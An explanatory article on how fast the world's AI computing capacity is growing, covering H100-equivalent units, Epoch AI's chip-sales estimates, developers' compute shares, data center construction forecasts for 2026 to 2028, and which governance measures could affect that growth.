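# The growth of global AI compute and whether governance can change it

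## What global AI compute is and how its growth is measured

AI compute is the computing power of chips built for training and running AI models. The world's supply of it has been growing two- to threefold a year. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, found in October 2026 that the capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5× a year since 2024. Many proposals for governing AI focus on chips and data centers because compute is one of the main inputs to AI progress and chips are physical objects with makers, buyers and locations.

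Judging whether governance can change the growth of compute is largely a matter of comparing a policy's effect with the growth that would have happened anyway. A law that stops one large data center, or an export ban that shuts one country out of the market, may matter a great deal to the people it affects but hardly change a world total that more than doubles in the same year. The comparison requires a common unit and clarity about which quantity is growing.

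### FLOP/s and the H100-equivalent

Engineers measure a chip's speed in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). One operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. FLOP without the "/s" is a count of operations, used to measure how much arithmetic a particular job took. Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, has a peak speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Running at that speed for a day, it would perform about 1.7 × 10^20 FLOP.

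Numbers like that are hard to hold in the head, so most estimates of global compute use the H100 itself as the unit. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, an open database of chip shipments, converts every other chip into H100-equivalents (H100e) this way:

H100e = number of chips × (the chip's peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ the H100's)

Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100 equivalents (H100e). Amazon's Trainium2 counts as about two thirds of an H100e. Because chips differ this much, the number of chips alone is a poor measure of compute. Epoch AI estimates that in the third quarter of 2025, Amazon added about 575,000 Trainium2 chips, or about 390,000 H100e, while Nvidia sold about 541,000 B300s, or about 1.37 million H100e.

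The "8-bit" in the definition is the number of binary digits the chip uses to store each number. Halving this precision roughly doubles the number of operations a chip can do per second (Epoch AI, *What you need to know about AI chips*, 2026), so chips have to be compared at the same precision. Epoch AI chose 8 bits because AI companies now widely use that format both for training models and for inference, or running finished models for users. The choice seldom matters much, since most chips speed up by about the same proportion when the numbers get shorter.

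A more serious weakness is that the unit is based on chips' published specifications. Real work also depends on how fast a chip can fetch data from memory and exchange it with other chips. According to a November 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, which accounts for memory and communication between chips, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6× in a year, compared with 2.6× for 8-bit compute. H100e therefore greatly understated growth for that kind of work. It remains the usual unit because AI chips are built for arithmetic and their specifications are public.

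### Stock, additions and doubling times

The installed stock is all the AI compute in existence at a given date. Annual additions are the compute that companies sell or install in one year. By the end of 2025, chip designers had sold about 20 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Some of that compute was not yet running, because chips take time to ship, install in racks and connect to power. If this takes one quarter, the working stock was about 16 million H100e. If it takes two, the working stock was about 12 million.

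These are estimates, because chip companies rarely publish unit sales. For Nvidia, *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) splits the company's reported revenue from AI computing among chip models and divides each share by a likely price per chip. The result can be checked against a statement by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the company had sold 4 million chips of the H100's generation for $100 billion outside China, or about $25,000 apiece. Few other chip estimates can be checked this way. For most estimates in the database, the top of the 90% interval is about twice the bottom. Nvidia's figures are the most certain and Amazon's the least.

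If additions grow by the same factor g every year, the stock eventually grows by g a year too. The two rates differ when the growth of additions speeds up or slows down. By Epoch AI's estimates, additions grew 2.7× in 2025 and the stock tripled, because the stock still reflected earlier, faster growth. An older Epoch AI figure, 3.3× a year since 2022, is described as growth in total available capacity, but the researchers fitted it to quarterly sales, which measure additions.

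Fast growth also means that most of the stock is recent. If the stock grows by a factor of g each year, the last year's additions make up 1 − 1/g of everything ever sold, which is 60% at 2.5× a year. The last two years make up 84%. The retirement of old chips, which the database leaves out, therefore has little effect on the total. For the same reason, freezing annual chip sales would still let the stock grow quickly. If a rule held sales at last year's level after a long run of 2.5× growth, the stock would grow by 60% in the first year and by almost 40% in the second.

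A growth factor is often easier to picture as a doubling time. After t months a quantity growing by g a year has multiplied by g^(t/12). Setting that equal to 2 and solving for t gives:

doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln g

| Growth factor per year | Doubling time | Growth over three years | Share of the stock less than a year old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 12 months | 8× | 50% |
| 2.5× | about 9 months | about 16× | 60% |
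| 3.3× | about 7 months | about 36× | 70% |

The two-month difference in doubling time between the second and third rows more than doubles the outcome after three years, so the choice of baseline can matter as much as the policy under study. A doubling time is also useful only if one knows what is doubling. The nine months that Epoch AI reports is the doubling time for additions to compute.

### The world, the developer and the training run

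"Compute" can mean the world's total stock of AI computing hardware, the hardware a single company has, or the calculations that go into a single model. These differ enormously in size, and their growth rates can too.

Frontier developers, the few companies that build the most capable models, each use a modest part of the stock. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025:

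| Developer | Compute in use (median, H100e) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e, a little under 40% of a working stock of 16 million. The rest probably goes to smaller model companies, people running openly available models, and systems largely unrelated to chatbots, such as those that pick advertisements and posts for social media feeds.

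OpenAI's figure is the best supported of the five. The company disclosed that its data centers had 1.9 gigawatts of electrical capacity at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimated the number of chips from that capacity, using the mix that Nvidia was selling at the time and the electricity each server draws. A second calculation, based on OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion for the year, gave 1.64 million H100e. The two results rest on different evidence and are within 6% of each other, which is close agreement for this field. Google DeepMind's interval is far wider because outsiders do not know how Google divides its chips between its AI laboratory and the rest of its business.

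The companies that use AI compute often don't own it. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent most of it from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Google owned around a quarter of all AI compute at the end of 2025, roughly five million H100e by Epoch AI's estimate. It rented much of this out, including some to Anthropic, which competes directly with Google's own AI laboratory. A rule that applies to chip owners would therefore affect a different set of companies than one that applies to users.

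The largest training run is measured differently, as a total in FLOP. The largest known run listed by Epoch AI trained xAI's Grok 4 and used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Larger runs may well exist, because the leading companies have disclosed little about training since early 2025. Running together at peak speed, the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 could do that much arithmetic in about three and a half hours. No real run could come near this, since chips fall short of their peak speed and nobody can link all of them together, but the comparison shows how small one run is compared with the world's yearly capacity.

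A large training run can use much of a single developer's computing capacity. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that a run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 GPUs (the type of chip Nvidia sells), at a time when OpenAI had about 500,000. Final training runs are still a minor part of developers' compute spending. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final runs for models it released. The rest went to experiments, generating training data and basic research.

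The stock of AI compute can grow without the largest training run growing right away. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, and Epoch AI notes that the growth of training runs slowed while companies kept building data centers. The capacity for larger runs therefore kept growing. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that by December 2025 the largest data center could complete more than 20 runs the size of GPT-4's every month.

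### From chip to use, and where governments can act

The output of new AI compute can grow only as fast as the slowest step in making chips and installing them in data centers. Nvidia and a few rivals, such as Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, design the chips. All of these companies except Huawei send nearly all their designs to TSMC, which makes the chips mainly in Taiwan. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. The part of the chip that does the arithmetic needs fast memory beside it, which comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. A step called advanced packaging joins the two on a thin piece of silicon. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes how other firms then build the packaged chips into servers and racks. The racks go into a data center, which has to supply cooling and electricity. One chip at full load draws about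 as much power as a microwave oven, and a data center needs roughly twice the power its chips alone consume.

Governments can intervene at several points along this path. They can restrict exports of manufacturing equipment and of components such as memory, which limits what another country can build for itself. They can also restrict exports of finished chips, as the United States has done toward China since October 2022. Data centers need land, building permits and a grid connection, which local or national authorities can refuse. Authorities can also declare a moratorium, a temporary legal halt to new permits or construction. Epoch AI notes that several governments already attach duties to models trained with more than a set number of FLOP. A government could also impose a compute cap, an upper limit on how much compute anyone may build, own or use for some purpose. Governments can also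 increase capacity by funding it.

These measures act on different quantities. A FLOP threshold applies to single training runs, so a company can comply with it while its fleet of chips keeps growing. An export ban mainly affects where chips go. Chips that one country cannot buy may be sold to another buyer, particularly when demand exceeds supply, and the world's stock then grows much as before. A halt to data center construction in one state prevents chips from being installed there, but TSMC can keep making them, so the effect on the total depends on whether the chips are stored or installed elsewhere.

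### Effective compute

Chips are also only one of two things that grow. Algorithmic progress means better methods that reach the same capability with less compute. Because of it, Epoch AI expects the smaller and cheaper models of the future to match today's best ones quickly. Researchers combine the two kinds of growth in a single quantity:

effective compute = physical compute × the gain from algorithmic progress

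As a hypothetical example, if a developer's number of chips grows 2.5-fold in a year and new methods halve the compute needed for any given result, its effective compute grows fivefold. If a law stopped the developer from adding chips that year but the methods improved just as much, its effective compute would still double.

The last condition matters a great deal because researchers find better methods partly by running experiments, which need chips, so a shortage of compute can hold back both factors at once. The gain from methods is also much harder to measure than the number of chips. Specification sheets and sales reports don't include it, so researchers have to infer it by comparing how much compute older and newer methods need to reach the same result.

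## What chip sales show about the rate of growth

Sales reports don't measure improvements in methods, but they are the best evidence of how fast physical compute is growing. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) estimates that quarterly sales have grown about 2.5× a year since 2024. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, from January 2026, was 3.3×. The estimates differ mostly because they cover different years, and partly because of how researchers count chips whose makers don't report unit sales.

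### From company accounts to H100-equivalents

Nvidia reports its data center revenue every quarter and separately reports a part of it called Compute, which covers AI chips and servers and has made up 80–85% of the total in recent years. In its *Methodology*, Epoch AI assumes that 95–99% of Compute revenue pays for hardware, and it splits that money among chip models based mostly on what Nvidia's executives tell investors.

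In the quarter that ended in January 2025, Nvidia took in about $11 billion from its new Blackwell generation, which at that point mostly meant the B200. Epoch AI puts the B200's average price between $33,000 and $42,000. At $37,000, $11 billion buys about 297,000 chips. Each can do 2.53 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so together they equal about 750,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). Across the full price range, the total would be between about 660,000 and 840,000. Nvidia's quarter ran from late October to late January, so Epoch AI assigns only part of it to the last calendar quarter of 2024, for which its database lists 508,000 H100e of B200s.

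By Jensen Huang's count, Nvidia had shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million Blackwells outside China up to October 2025. (He gave the Blackwell figure as 6 million because he counted the two pieces of silicon in each package separately.) Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Its Blackwell figure is about 15% lower than Huang's, but its figure for the older chips is higher, so its total in H100e is only about 7% below his.

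Google's chips take more guesswork. Google designs its TPUs and buys them from Broadcom, a chip company that handles the detailed design and orders production from TSMC. Broadcom's AI chip revenue was about $20 billion in 2025. Its executives put the share of custom processors at roughly 65%, or $13 billion, and Epoch AI attributes about $12 billion of that to Google. To get a price per chip, the researchers add up the cost of the silicon, memory, packaging and other parts and then allow for Broadcom's profit:

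price = production cost ÷ (1 − Broadcom's gross margin)

With a 60% margin, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500. Epoch AI's range for the TPUv7 is $9,800 to $14,700, and one outside estimate is as low as $8,000.

The researchers also have to guess which TPU models Google was buying in each quarter, and this can matter more than the price. In January 2026 they revised those guesses, mainly by assuming that production switches faster from one model to the next, and also lowered their estimate of Broadcom's margins. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, these changes raised the estimated number of chips by about 5%, spending by 3% and computing power by 36%.

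Indirect estimates of chip numbers can be far off, as they were for Amazon's Trainium2. Until early 2026, You and colleagues based their estimate on two large data centers that Amazon had built for Anthropic, which they assumed held about half of all Trainium2 chips. They estimated a total of 2.5 million, with a plausible range of 2 to 3 million. In February Amazon announced that it had 1.4 million, and Epoch AI corrected its database in March. The older version counted 575,000 Trainium2 chips for the third quarter of 2025 alone, while the corrected timeline has about 650,000 for the whole second half of that year. The error was roughly 740,000 H100e, or about 4% of the world total.

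For Huawei, the researchers rely on outside analysts, whose estimates differ widely. The US Commerce Department estimated that Huawei would make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis projected about 800,000. Epoch AI uses the higher figure, which works out to 530,000 H100e. This is about 5% or less of what all the tracked companies sold that year, so even a fourfold error would hardly change the world total, though it would greatly affect estimates of China's own production.

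Most of these inputs are ranges, so for several of the makers Epoch AI runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with prices, margins and product shares drawn at random from their ranges. The median result becomes the estimate, and the spread of results gives the 90% interval. As the Trainium2 case shows, that interval is only as reliable as the input ranges.

Estimated growth rates are more reliable than the chip counts they are based on. If the assumed prices were 10% too high every year, the database would undercount chips by the same proportion every year, and the growth rate would be the same. The growth rate is wrong only when the error changes over time, for instance when researchers date the switch to a more powerful chip too early or too late.

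### Why the estimates differ

| Epoch AI's estimate | What it measures | Growth factor per year |
|---|---|---|
| Older estimate | All Nvidia compute sold to date, since 2019 | 2.3× |
| January 2026 | Quarterly sales of all large designers, since 2022 | 3.3× (90% interval 2.7–4.1) |
| October 2026 | Quarterly sales of all large designers, since 2024 | About 2.5×, after roughly 6× in 2023 |

The oldest of the three covers only one company and measures a cumulative total. It also includes several years before ChatGPT's release, when far fewer buyers wanted AI chips. It is therefore not evidence that growth has held steady at a little over 2× since 2019.

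Epoch AI made its January estimate by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of quarterly sales, since steady exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. If the line rises by b per quarter, sales grow by a factor of e^(4b) per year. The interval of 2.7 to 4.1 reflects how far individual quarters lie from the line, but not the uncertainty about prices and product mix.

A single line is a poor description of these years, because growth was slowing throughout. Adding up the chips in the January database gives 74,000 H100e for the third quarter of 2022, 394,000 a year later, 1.36 million in 2024 and 3.89 million in 2025. Sales thus grew 5.3×, then 3.5×, then 2.9×. (Correcting the Trainium2 figures would lower the last total by about 5%.)

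The estimated growth rate therefore depends heavily on the starting date. A line fitted to the January figures from the second quarter of 2022 to the third quarter of 2025 gives growth of about 3.9× a year. Starting the line in 2024 gives about 2.7×, close to the October estimate. The January database also has incomplete quarters at both ends, and including them lowers the 3.9× to about 3.4×, so the published 3.3× may be somewhat low for its period. However, the data include companies other than Nvidia and Google only from 2024, and adding them partway through overstates growth. Nvidia and Google alone give roughly 3.5×.

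The causes of the 2023 surge are hard to repeat. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had just created a rush of demand, and Nvidia had just begun selling the H100, which did about three times as much arithmetic as its predecessor, the A100. The 2.5× figure is the better starting point for projections because it excludes that year and uses newer data.

### Is growth still slowing?

Epoch AI finds some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024, but the slowdown isn't statistically significant. The period contains only about ten quarters, so one unusually strong or weak quarter can change the estimated trend.

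Nvidia's product cycle may also explain a weak patch. The prices and speeds in Epoch AI's database show how much compute buyers got for their money with each chip:

| Nvidia chip | First sold | Typical price | H100e per chip | Price per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | $12,000 | 0.32 | $38,000 |
| H100 | Late 2022 | $25,000 | 1 | $25,000 |
| B200 | Late 2024 | $37,000 | 2.53 | $14,600 |
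| B300 | Mid-2025 | $43,000 | 2.53 | $17,000 |

The H100 and the B200 each made compute much cheaper, but the B300 didn't, at least when compute is measured in H100e. The B300 costs more than the B200, largely because it has more memory, but the database lists the same 8-bit speed for both. As customers moved from the B200 to the B300, each dollar bought about 14% less H100e. Growth in Nvidia's H100e sales then had to come entirely from selling more chips.

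Nvidia recently started shipping its next generation of chips, Rubin, but had not booked any Rubin sales by the end of its fiscal quarter in July 2026. If growth picks up once it records those sales, the recent weak growth was probably due to the gap between generations. If growth doesn't pick up, the case for a real slowdown becomes much stronger.

Growth can be uneven from quarter to quarter, as Google's purchases show. Somala and You (2026), in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, estimate that TPU shipments, measured in compute, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. The number of chips rose by about 65%, to roughly 800,000, and the rest of the increase came from a shift to more powerful chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, say the jump helped keep world growth at 2.5×. TPU shipments also grew 2.5× over the full year, from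 about 800,000 H100e in the third quarter of 2025, according to the January database, to 2 million. Most of that increase came in the last three months.

Nvidia's Compute revenue rose 2.6×, from $38.9 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2024 to $102.3 billion in the next. Over roughly the same period, the computing power it sold, measured in H100e, grew about threefold. Most of that growth came from customers spending more, and a smaller part came from chips that provided more compute per dollar. This kind of trend depends on budgets continuing to grow.

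### Why the stock tripled in 2025

The stock could triple in 2025 while additions grew only 2.7×, because the stock's growth depends on how large the year's additions are compared with everything sold before:

growth factor of the stock = 1 + additions during the year ÷ stock at the start of the year

If the stock tripled to 20 million in 2025, it started the year at about 6.7 million, and companies added about 13.3 million. If those additions were 2.7 times the additions in 2024, then companies added about 4.9 million in 2024, which leaves only about 1.7 million from all earlier years. The January database has a similar total, about 1.6 million, for 2022 and 2023 together. The stock grew faster than additions did because it was still small at the start of 2025 compared with what the industry could produce in a year.

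This effect wears off as the stock gets larger. If additions grow by a constant factor g, each year's growth in the stock follows from the year before:

stock growth next year = 1 + g × (1 − 1 ÷ stock growth this year)

With g at 2.5 and stock growth of 3× in 2025, the formula gives about 2.7× for 2026 and 2.6× for 2027. After that it approaches 2.5×. The last two rows of the table are an illustration of this arithmetic and not a forecast:

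| Year | Additions (million H100e) | Stock at year's end (million H100e) | Growth of the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 4.9 | 6.7 | 3.9× |
| 2025 | 13.3 | 20 | 3.0× |
| 2026 (illustration) | 33 | 53 | 2.7× |
| 2027 (illustration) | 83 | 137 | 2.6× |

In this example, the growth of the stock falls from 3× to 2.6× in two years while sales keep growing at the same rate. Slower growth in the stock therefore does not by itself show that chip production has run into trouble or that a policy has worked. The size of the stock also depends on how fast sales grow. It would reach 100 million H100e by the end of 2027 if sales grew 2× a year, and about 210 million if they grew 3.3× a year.

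### Evidence from supercomputers and inference

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) measures the growth of compute using public information on individual machines instead of chip sales. The researchers collected data on more than 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025, including every system they could find that, when it started up, had at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading system. They estimate that this covers 10–20% of existing AI supercomputer capacity. According to Epoch AI's summary, the performance of the leading systems grew 2.5× a year, while their power requirements and hardware costs doubled every year.

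The supercomputer data are independent of Nvidia's and Broadcom's accounts, although the same institute compiled both datasets. The two 2.5× figures match partly by coincidence, because the one for supercomputers describes the largest single machines since 2019 and the one for chip sales describes the whole market since 2024. The study does show very fast growth in the machines themselves, so the growth in AI hardware isn't just a product of the way Epoch AI converts revenue into chips.

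The largest sites have recently grown faster than the market. By Epoch AI's estimate, the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data center has grown about 3.3× a year since August 2024, which means doubling every seven months. The record holder had about 80,000 H100e that August and about 300,000 by June 2025. Developers can get larger machines even if world sales grow no faster, by putting a larger share of the chips in one place.

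*AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) calculates the growth in capacity for running AI agents, using a new measure, the Inference Performance Index. This capacity grew 4.6× while 8-bit compute grew 2.6×, so each unit of compute became about 1.8 times as useful for running agents in a year. Memory strongly affects this capacity because a model that is writing text has to fetch large amounts of data for every word or so, and the processor often waits for it.

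The two measures should differ for the B300. Measured in H100e, it is a more expensive B200, but a buyer who wants to run large models is also paying for memory, which H100e doesn't include. The apparent lull in 2026 may therefore look smaller to companies that serve AI models than it does in the sales figures. Li's comparison covers only one year and one kind of work, so it is too early to treat 4.6× as a trend. Still, a forecast of how many AI agents the world can run will be too low if it assumes that their number grows only as fast as H100e.

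### What sales figures leave out

The database covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei and the Chinese designer Cambricon. Meta, Microsoft, Intel and several startups also have AI chips. Epoch AI thinks these companies together probably account for less than 10% of the world's AI compute, though it acknowledges that its research on most of them was shallow. Omitting them has a limited effect on the growth estimate. If they had gone from nothing to 10% of sales in a single year, true growth that year would have been about 2.8× instead of 2.5×.

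The database also doesn't subtract retired chips, but this matters even less for now. Epoch AI estimates that an Nvidia chip typically lasts three to six years, and the January database's chips from 2022 and 2023 make up only about 8% of the stock at the end of 2025. If owners had scrapped all of them, the total would have fallen from 20 million H100e to a little over 18 million. Retirements would become important only if sales slowed sharply, because old chips would then make up much more of the stock.

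Sales figures also don't show how the chips are used. A processor counts the same whether it trains a new model, answers users' questions, chooses advertisements or sits idle between jobs. The totals don't show which developer or country ends up with the compute either, so researchers have to estimate that from other records.

The largest gap concerns chips that aren't running yet. Epoch AI tries to count chips once they are delivered and ready to install, but its sources count them at different stages. Nvidia's accounts record when it books a sale. Amazon said only that its 1.4 million chips had "landed", which could mean delivered or already in operation.

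A constant delay between sale and use reduces the working stock but has little effect on its growth rate, while a delay that gets longer can slow its growth a lot. Suppose that chips took one quarter to switch on at the end of 2025, making the working stock about 16 million H100e, and that sales then grew as in the illustration above. If the delay stayed at one quarter, about 42 million H100e would be running at the end of 2026, or 2.6 times as much. If shortages of power or finished buildings stretched the delay to two quarters, the figure would be about 33 million, or 2.1 times as much. Chip sales would be the same in both cases, at least until customers with uninstalled chips began to cut their orders.

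## What construction and spending show about 2026 to 2028

A large data center takes a year or more to build, so projects already under construction are a good guide to how much compute can start running in 2027 and a weaker guide for 2028. In October 2026, these projects suggested that data center capacity would grow much faster. In November, the research firm SemiAnalysis cut its forecasts of spending on AI chips by 19% for 2027 and by more for later years, but most of the US capacity due in 2027 was already under construction.

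### What permits and satellite images show

Analysts track data centers through permits, company statements and satellite images. The images can reveal delays that a company has not announced. In March 2025 the developer DataOne planned to have 100 megawatts running by the end of the year at a New Jersey site for the cloud company Nebius. In September an executive still described the first 50-megawatt building as nearly complete. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) estimated from December images of the building's chillers, which remove heat, that only about 25 megawatts was running.

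Epoch AI uses similar records for its public database. When it launched the database in late 2025, it covered 13 US sites with about 15% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By September 2026 it covered 86 sites and about 44%, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI also lists which site has held, or should soon hold, the record for computing capacity:

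| Date | Largest site | Capacity (H100e) | Status in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 470,000 | Running |
| May 2026 | Meta Prometheus | 760,000 | Running |
| July 2026 | SpaceXAI Colossus 2 | 1.1 million | Planned |
| October 2027 | Google DeepMind's Goodnight | 2.0 million | Planned |
| November 2027 | QTS Cedar Rapids | 3.5 million | Planned |
| January 2028 | Meta Hyperion | 3.7 million | Planned |

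By November 2026, Epoch AI was describing Colossus 2 as the world's largest AI data center, in line with the June schedule. From Colossus 2 to Hyperion, the record would double about every ten months, compared with every seven months since 2024. This apparent slowdown may not be real, because companies could still expand other sites before 2028.

Since mid-2024, the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months, or grown about 2.3× a year, while the record for compute has grown about 3.3× a year. Each gigawatt (GW) at the largest sites has therefore provided about 1.4 times as much compute as the year before, mainly because newer chips do more arithmetic for the same electricity. Estimates of compute based on forecasts in gigawatts need to account for this improvement.

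### The forecast of 50 GW in 2027

*Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) forecast in October that the world would add about 50 GW of data center capacity in 2027. By its estimate, that is roughly as much as the entire industry had built by the end of 2024. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold through 2025 would need about 30 GW at full load, including cooling and other equipment, which is close to the peak demand of New York State.

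The best evidence for the forecast is 40 campuses with more than 24 GW in advanced construction, all due in 2027. Most are more than half finished, with cooling and electrical equipment installed outside. Several hundred smaller or less advanced sites would have to supply the rest of the forecast capacity.

The investor Brad Gerstner quoted SemiAnalysis's forecast for 2027 as 43 GW on a podcast, where he called it too aggressive and guessed that only about 25 GW would open. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues use 50 GW throughout their reply and don't explain the difference, which may come from an earlier version of their model. SemiAnalysis also has a figure of 43.5 GW, but that is for 13 US states in 2028. Gerstner's guess looks low, since the 40 campuses would almost reach it on their own, but it could still be right if many of them are delayed until 2028.

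The same article's headline puts leases signed so far in 2026 at $1.3 trillion, but its text gives "slightly under" $1 trillion of binding leases. The smaller figure is the better measure of commitment because it covers only binding leases. The larger one may include contracts that tenants can still cancel, but the article doesn't say so.

These forecasts can be roughly converted into compute. The 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 needed about 30 GW, or 1.5 kilowatts each. If compute per gigawatt keeps improving by 1.4× a year, the power needed per H100e falls to a little over 0.7 kilowatts in 2027.

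| Capacity added in 2027 | Compute it could hold | Growth of additions from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 GW | 68 million H100e | 2.3× a year |
| 43 GW | 58 million H100e | 2.1× a year |
| 25 GW | 34 million H100e | 1.6× a year |

Continuing the recent trend in chip sales, growth of 2.5× a year, would require 83 million H100e in 2027. Even the most optimistic construction forecast is slightly below that, although the difference is well within the error of such a calculation. The table assumes that all the new space goes to AI chips, which makes its figures too high. It also assumes that SemiAnalysis's gigawatts include power for cooling. If they cover only computing equipment, the same capacity would support more chips.

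### The dispute over delays in 2026

In February 2026, the data firm Sightline Climate reported that up to half of the data center projects due worldwide that year could be late. It found about 5 GW under construction and up to 11 GW that companies had announced but not visibly begun, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Building usually takes 12 to 18 months, so the projects not yet begun could open in 2026 only if developers worked unusually fast. Sightline still expected 2026 to set a record for new capacity and knew of only nine outright cancellations.

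The claim became stronger as it spread. In April Bloomberg published a version for the United States alone, reporting that about 5 GW of an expected 12 GW was under construction. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, other outlets then wrote that half of all planned data centers had been delayed or canceled. Patrizio (2026), published in July, has a more careful headline: up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026 "could be delayed".

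SemiAnalysis replied in June that Sightline had counted the wrong projects. By its own count, the two largest cloud companies alone had more than 5 GW under construction in the United States, not including what other developers were building for them. It also argued that most of the supposedly late projects had never had a realistic chance of opening in 2026. One developer had announced a 5 GW campus called Data City, with 300 MW due in 2026, but satellite images showed no work at the site. Another had announced a 1.2 GW site in Texas, but only 50 MW of it was due that year. SemiAnalysis treats a project as likely to go ahead once it has at least two of land, a source of power and permits.

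Chip sales support the first part of this reply. Sightline counted nearly 6 GW of data centers opening in 2025, but the chips sold that year would need almost 20 GW at Epoch AI's ratio of power to compute. Even if every chip took six months to install, those that started running in 2025 needed about 10 GW. Some of these chips went into older buildings, but the gap is large enough to suggest that Sightline's database misses much of the construction.

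Openings in 2026 point the same way. Between January and May, by Epoch AI's estimates, six US sites added about 1.85 million H100e, which would need between 2 and 3 GW:

- Meta's Prometheus
- Amazon's New Carlisle site
- SpaceXAI's Colossus 2
- Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin
- OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas
- a Google site in Pryor, Oklahoma

These are some of the year's biggest successes, so they can't show what share of all projects ran late. But they make it hard to believe that only 5 GW was on its way for the entire year.

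Some large projects were late. Oracle expected to hand over its New Mexico campus for OpenAI in the first half of 2027, but SemiAnalysis now forecasts 2029. State officials doubted that the campus's gas turbines would stay under a pollution limit, so Oracle switched to fuel cells. The fuel cells also need gas, but the only planned pipeline lost its route across state land. Martucci (2026), in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*, lists shortages of skilled workers and equipment among the problems facing even well-funded projects.

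SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest in promoting its own estimates. It sells its database to investors, technology companies and equipment makers, and its articles advertise that database while dismissing rival estimates. The firm also has an incentive to be accurate, because customers have reason to drop a forecaster who is often wrong, but most of the site list is behind a paywall, so outsiders can't check the total. Its main evidence that nothing had gone wrong in 2026 was that its own forecasts for North America had changed by less than 5% in six months, which doesn't show that those forecasts were right.

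No final count of 2026 openings is available yet, but two later pieces of evidence suggest the year went roughly as planned. SemiAnalysis left its 2026 chip forecast almost unchanged when it cut its forecasts on November 13, according to 456X Semi-AI (2026), in *SemiAnalysis Slashes AI Accelerator Outlook*. Only 1.4% of rental data center space in the main US markets was vacant in the first half of the year, as Vincent (2026) reports in *CBRE*. Sightline may well have been right that many announced projects would be late, but the delays did not halve capacity growth.

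### What the spending buys

The market research firm TrendForce expects capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets, here mainly chips, data centers and power equipment) by nine large cloud companies to reach $957 billion in 2026, up 106% from 2025. It forecasts more than $1.5 trillion for 2027, up another 60%, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. The nine include the Chinese companies ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu.

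Forecasts for 2026 mostly rose during the year. Wall Street's consensus for AI spending went from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026). TrendForce also raised its growth forecast for 2027 from 50% to 60%.

Not all of this money buys more compute. When memory or transformers become more expensive, companies can spend more and get the same number of chips, so spending overstates growth. When a new chip does more arithmetic per dollar or per watt, spending understates it. A rough conversion has to allow for both:

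growth in compute added = growth in spending ÷ growth in cost per GW × growth in compute per GW

The cost of building 1 GW of AI data center rose from about $40 billion in 2024 to more than $60 billion in 2026, or about 22% a year, according to *SemiAnalysis创始人深度解析*, 李's account of an October conference in the United States. With compute per gigawatt growing 1.4× a year, TrendForce's 106% increase in spending for 2026 would buy about 2.4 times as much new compute as in 2025, which is close to the growth in chip sales. The 60% increase for 2027 would buy about 1.9 times as much as in 2026 if costs keep rising at the same pace, or 2.3 times as much if they stop rising. These estimates are rough because companies pay for buildings long before they open and spend some of the money on ordinary cloud services.

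Component prices are hard to predict even a few months ahead. According to 张's *SemiAnalysis最新访谈*, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel said in July that memory prices had risen about fourfold and could rise another two to three times. By November SemiAnalysis was forecasting cheaper high-bandwidth memory, the kind that sits beside AI chips.

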